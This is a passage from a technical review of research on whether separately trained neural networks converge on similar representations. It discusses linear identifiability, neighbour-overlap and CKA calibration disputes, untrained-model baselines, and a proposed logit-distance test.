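Weight decay instead favors the smallest sum of squared weights, which occurs at (1, 1) in the first network and (1, 2) in the second, so one cloud of hidden vectors is round and the other is stretched. The earlier result of Braun and colleagues, that the smallest weights leave only a rotation undetermined, applies to networks trained on the same inputs. Here the inputs differ, and the solution with the smallest weights depends on them.

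Ziyin and Chuang note that the agreement also fails if one network's inputs contain features that the other's lack, if an invertible matrix transforms one network's targets, or if training stops at a saddle point. It fails as well in the idealised limit of continuous training, where the result depends on the starting weights. These conditions limit what the theorem can explain, because developers normally train large models with weight decay, and an image model and a language model predict different things. The theorem explains how an optimiser could remove the remaining freedom in the inner layers, but only for networks that share their targets and whose inputs correspond one to one.

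Bangachev and colleagues object that the linear setting is too simple, because a network whose layers all agree up to rotation and scale is equivalent to a single layer. Shi and colleagues proved that whether distances agree in a linear autoencoder also depends on the training procedure. Their tests confirmed this in the linear model, but several predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

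### Shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues instead attribute the agreement between models to linear structure in what the models represent. In their account, each object X has a short list of attributes that doesn't depend on the model or the kind of data. A model's vector for X is a weighted sum of its vectors for these attributes, plus noise. The attribute vectors, weights and noise differ between models.

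If a model's attribute vectors are nearly perpendicular and its noise is small, the inner product of two objects depends mostly on the attributes they share. For example, if each object has four equally weighted attributes, a dog and a cat that share three have an inner product of about 0.75, while a dog and a ship that share none have one of about 0. Two models can therefore agree on which objects are close even though their exact distances differ.

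Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this statement, but its guarantee is loose. If the weights are equal, the attribute vectors are exactly perpendicular and the noise has length 0.1 (the object vectors have length 1), then objects that share at least 70% of their attributes have an inner product of at least 0.4, but objects with an inner product of at least 0.4 are only guaranteed to share 10%. The result also doesn't imply linear equivalence, because if there are more attributes than dimensions, two models can arrange the attribute vectors differently, and there may be no single linear map that matches them all.

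They trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors of 24 models of images, text or both. Neighbour overlap between models was usually higher for the sparse features than for the original vectors, especially between images and text. We would expect this if the features correspond to shared attributes, although discarding noise could also raise the overlap. In a separate test on common English words, language models and text-embedding models agreed more on frequent words than on rarer ones, which supports the account's claim about noise.

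The account assumes that pictures and captions have the same attributes and that models represent attributes linearly. It does not derive either assumption from training. The first assumption fails when, for example, a caption leaves out the colour of a dog in the photograph.

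## Do measured similarities between models show convergence

The theoretical arguments for convergence assume idealised worlds, so the claim that real models converge depends on measurements. Most of the later studies dispute the measurements that Huh and colleagues made.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 image models with one another by measuring how much each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours overlapped between models, using 1,000 photographs of places. It also counted how many of 19 classification tasks each model's vectors could solve, meaning they reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved more tasks had more neighbours in common with one another. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks of one architecture, trained with one contrastive method on different image collections, some of them synthetic. The models that solved the most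 tasks probably also had the most similar training data, and this design can't separate the effect of performance from the effect of similar data.

Huh and colleagues' second experiment compared image models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten pictures nearest to it in the image model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model, and counted the matches. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. They averaged each language model's vectors over the tokens of a caption, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and kept the highest score.

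The overlap rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict web text. It was also higher for better image models, and for CLIP, which learns from captions. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched, though two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

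### More pictures to choose from

A collection of only 1,024 pictures may contain just a few vehicles, so two models can agree on the neighbours of a car photograph because there are few plausible candidates. *Back into Plato's Cave* tests this by searching for the neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures in much larger collections. For the image model DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion weights, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1, when the collection grew to 15 million pictures. In a large collection, the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption that names the same make of car, so their neighbours differ even though both choices are reasonable.

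The overlap stayed stable as the collection grew when k was kept at 1% of its size. The paper concludes that image and language models share broad categories but not fine detail. It also found that the rise in similarity with language-model ability levels off for recent models and is much weaker with a million pictures.

Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 pictures but the nearest 0.00007% of 15 million, so the overlap scores at the two sizes aren't directly comparable. At 15 million pictures, an overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. Shi and colleagues argue that the fall comes at least partly from this change of scale. They measured how the overlap changed for three types of pair when the number of pictures grew 64-fold, from 256 to 16,384. For image models paired with language models, the median fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, about 9% of its starting value. Their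 fitted slopes imply that pairs of image models kept about 42% of their overlap, and that pairs of Pythia models trained from different random starts kept about 96%. A change of scale therefore doesn't make the overlap collapse unless the models also disagree about fine detail, which two runs of one language model hardly do.

### The dispute over calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of image and language models on 204 pairs and asked how much of each score was due to chance. Wider models have a higher CKA by chance, as an earlier section showed. Deeper models also tend to score higher by chance, because the highest of many layer comparisons is usually larger than the highest of a few, even if the models are unrelated.

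To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that pictures no longer had their own, and recomputed everything, including the choice of the best pair of layers. Repeating this gives a threshold that unrelated models would exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the score is below the threshold. If a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, its calibrated score is 0.20. If a larger model scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65, its calibrated score is 0.14, so a rise in the raw score has become a fall.

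Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on the best rotation between the two sets of vectors, it lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, a narrower claim they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, but found little evidence that models converge on distances.

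Shi and colleagues objected that taking the maximum before calibrating can remove a trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and that may not be the pair with the highest score. Suppose one pair scores 0.50 with a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.45 with a chance level of 0.40. Calibrating the maximum compares 0.50 with about 0.40 and gives 0.17, while calibrating the first pair alone would give 0.44.

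They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with an image model, averaged over image models.

| Family | Weights | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
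| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. This undermines the conclusion that the growth in global similarity is an artefact, but doesn't establish that it is real. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a trend to be statistically significant.

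The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme coordinates, because transformers have a few coordinates with very large values. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step and only scaled the vectors to equal length, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So the rise in neighbour overlap, which both sides of the dispute accept, also depends on how the vectors are prepared, at least at a fixed layer in this family.

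### Shared neighbours and shared distances

Neighbour overlap considers only which inputs are nearest to each other, whereas CKA uses the numerical similarities between all inputs. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences, in range and in the use of numerical values, on the same 204 pairs. Its global counterpart to neighbour overlap is the number of links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs.

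The share of common links rose with model ability much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But Shi et al. point out that the tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour. In their measurements, these links made up about 88% of those shared by an image model's tree and a language model's tree, so the global score mostly repeats the local one. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but their match rate showed no clear trend with size.

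You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

exp(−|log(D / D′)| / τ),

where D and D′ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. Neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its value at these three settings, and the tree score kept 83%, 35% and 6%. The drop at τ = 0.1 is about what we would expect if the models' distances typically differed by 10% or so.

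The rise with ability also weakened as τ shrank, which You and colleagues take as evidence that distances converge much less than neighbours do. The middle settings support this better than the strictest one, τ = 0.0001, where a difference of 0.1% cuts a weight to about 0.00005. The score then depends on a few near-exact matches, and noise could hide a trend.

### Untrained models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They took each model's vectors at the last token of the question and averaged the linear CKA over all 91 pairs of models. The average was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for untrained models with random weights. Neighbour overlap was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592).

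Chance probably inflates both CKA scores, because every model has more dimensions than there were questions. Two unrelated sets of Gaussian vectors with 1,536 dimensions, the width of the smallest model, would have a CKA of about 0.66 on 800 inputs if they varied equally in every direction. Usama and Chang did not compare the scores with scores from shuffled questions. But the chance level of neighbour overlap is below 0.01, so the agreement between untrained models must have another cause. One likely cause is that random layers partly preserve which texts have similar words, lengths and formats, and the questions came from four benchmarks with different formats.

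This baseline shows that a high similarity between trained models need not come from anything they learned. Usama and Chang also conclude that training drives models apart, which they regard as the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies. That conclusion is less secure, because training could first replace the similarities that come from word overlap and then bring models together as they improve. Testing this requires comparing trained models of different ability, as Huh and colleagues did. The average similarity also depends heavily on which layers are compared. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before the point where a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after it.

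Their other main result is harder to reconcile with convergence on a model of reality. CKA was higher on questions that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). In mathematics the order was reversed, with 0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, found that neighbour overlap between some models that predict the next state of a simulated environment increased over the first ten passes through the training data. The overlap did not rise steadily with longer training. The study adds little evidence of a linear relation because they connected the models with nonlinear networks.

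### Why neighbour overlap is a poor test of linear identifiability

The linear identifiability theorem does not predict high neighbour overlap. If points are spread evenly over a square and a second model stretches one of the two coordinates by a factor of 100, the two representations are exactly linearly related but share only about 13% of each point's ten nearest neighbours. This is almost the same as the 0.135 for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. A low score therefore doesn't rule out a linear relation between two representations.

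A high nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't show that two models' representations are linearly related. Suppose one model places 1,024 inputs at equal intervals on a line, and another spaces them evenly in the same order around a circle, except for a gap of 10 degrees between the first and the last. Every input has the same ten nearest neighbours in both models, so the overlap is 1. But the best linear map from the circle to the line explains only about 66% of the variance.

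The change in overlap as the collection grows is more informative than its level. For the stretched square, the overlap stays near 13% whether there are a thousand points or a million, because the same stretch applies at every scale. Shi and colleagues conjecture that, as inputs are added, the overlap approaches a value above zero if the two representations are smoothly related, and zero if one model separates inputs that lie arbitrarily close together in the other. If so, the fall to 0.008 would be evidence against any smooth relation between image and text representations, including a linear one. We would expect such a fall if several different photographs fit the same caption. However, the conjecture is unproven, and in hundreds of dimensions even 15 million pictures may be too few for the overlap to be close to its limit.

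Besides comparing models that have no outputs in common, Huh and colleagues' protocol differs from the theorem's setting in two ways. It uses the best-matching layers from anywhere in the two networks, not just the last layers. It also averages the vectors of a caption's tokens, whereas a language model computes the embedding f(x) at the last token. When Huh and colleagues used only the last token, they found no strong agreement.

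Shi and colleagues showed that two models' representations can agree linearly without agreeing on neighbours, distances or CKA. They trained pairs of linear autoencoders, for which any two optimal solutions on the same data differ only by an invertible linear map. Without weight decay, none of 500 pairs trained in the limit of unlimited data passed the tests for these three measures. The pairs did reliably pass a test of whether the two sets of vectors span the same space across inputs, which a linear relation requires. The encoders stretched some directions about 2.2 times as much as others, by amounts that depended on their random starting weights. With weight decay, the pairs passed all the tests.

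Nonlinear networks may agree more reliably than this. All 96 pairs of image classifiers trained on 250,000 pictures without weight decay agreed on neighbours, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that they would not do so reliably.

### What a relevant measurement would look like

Testing linear identifiability in trained models would require two models with the same outputs and a measure of how close their logits are. A small KL divergence is not enough, as Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues proved that closeness in logits is enough. For two models of width d,

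mean CCA ≥ 1 − δ² / (d μ),

where δ is the logit distance, with the squared differences summed over outputs and averaged over inputs. The number μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of one model's centred logits. It measures how much the logits vary in the weakest of the d directions that the model uses. Differences in the logits have the largest effect on the embedding along that direction.

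Suppose a model has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, like GPT-2, and μ = 1. The bound then guarantees a mean CCA of 0.9 only if δ² is at most 77, which is an average difference of about 0.04 per logit. GPT-2 Small's nearly unused directions suggest that μ is close to zero, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

The KL divergence can't replace δ in practice. If neither model gives any output a probability below p, Nielsen and colleagues prove that δ² is at most 4(log p)²/p times the KL divergence. With 50,257 tokens, p can be at most 1/50,257, so a KL divergence of 0.01 guarantees at best that δ² is below about 236,000, compared with the 77 needed above.

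A useful test would therefore do the following:

- Measure the logit distance on a large sample of text, and compare it with how much the logits vary in each direction.
- Fit f = A f′ at the last layer on some texts and compute R² on texts of a different kind. If either model has unused dimensions, project onto the parts that affect the logits first.
- Check that the same A, in the form A⁻ᵀ, relates the shifted unembeddings.
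- Repeat the fit with shuffled inputs, to find the chance level, and with untrained networks of the same architecture, to find how much agreement comes from the architecture and the input text.

Because R² gives most weight to directions with large variance, the test should also report the fit in low-variance directions, which can matter for predictions. A poor result would show that the logits of separately trained models aren't close enough to equal for us to learn much about those models from the theorem. The theorem itself is proved, so it would still hold. If the linear fit were good even though the logits were far apart, the theorem could not explain it.

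None of the studies named here combines these steps. The closest are the distillation experiments in Nielsen and colleagues' 2026 paper, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher. On synthetic data and the image dataset CIFAR-100, students trained to match the teacher's logits had a higher mean CCA with it than students trained to minimise the KL divergence. On a third dataset, the logit-matched students also preserved more of the concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. These results support the link between logits and embeddings. But the students were trained to copy a teacher, so the experiments don't show whether two independently trained models end up close enough.

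For ordinary runs, each study provides only part of the evidence. Nelson and colleagues fitted a linear map between the last layers of two Pythia runs but did not report the logit distance. Izzo compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia runs but not their vectors. Sadeghi and Becker tested their linear maps on new kinds of text, but the maps were between middle layers of models with different vocabularies. The nine runs of Pythia 70M compared in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* have the same width and vocabulary, so they would suit the full test.
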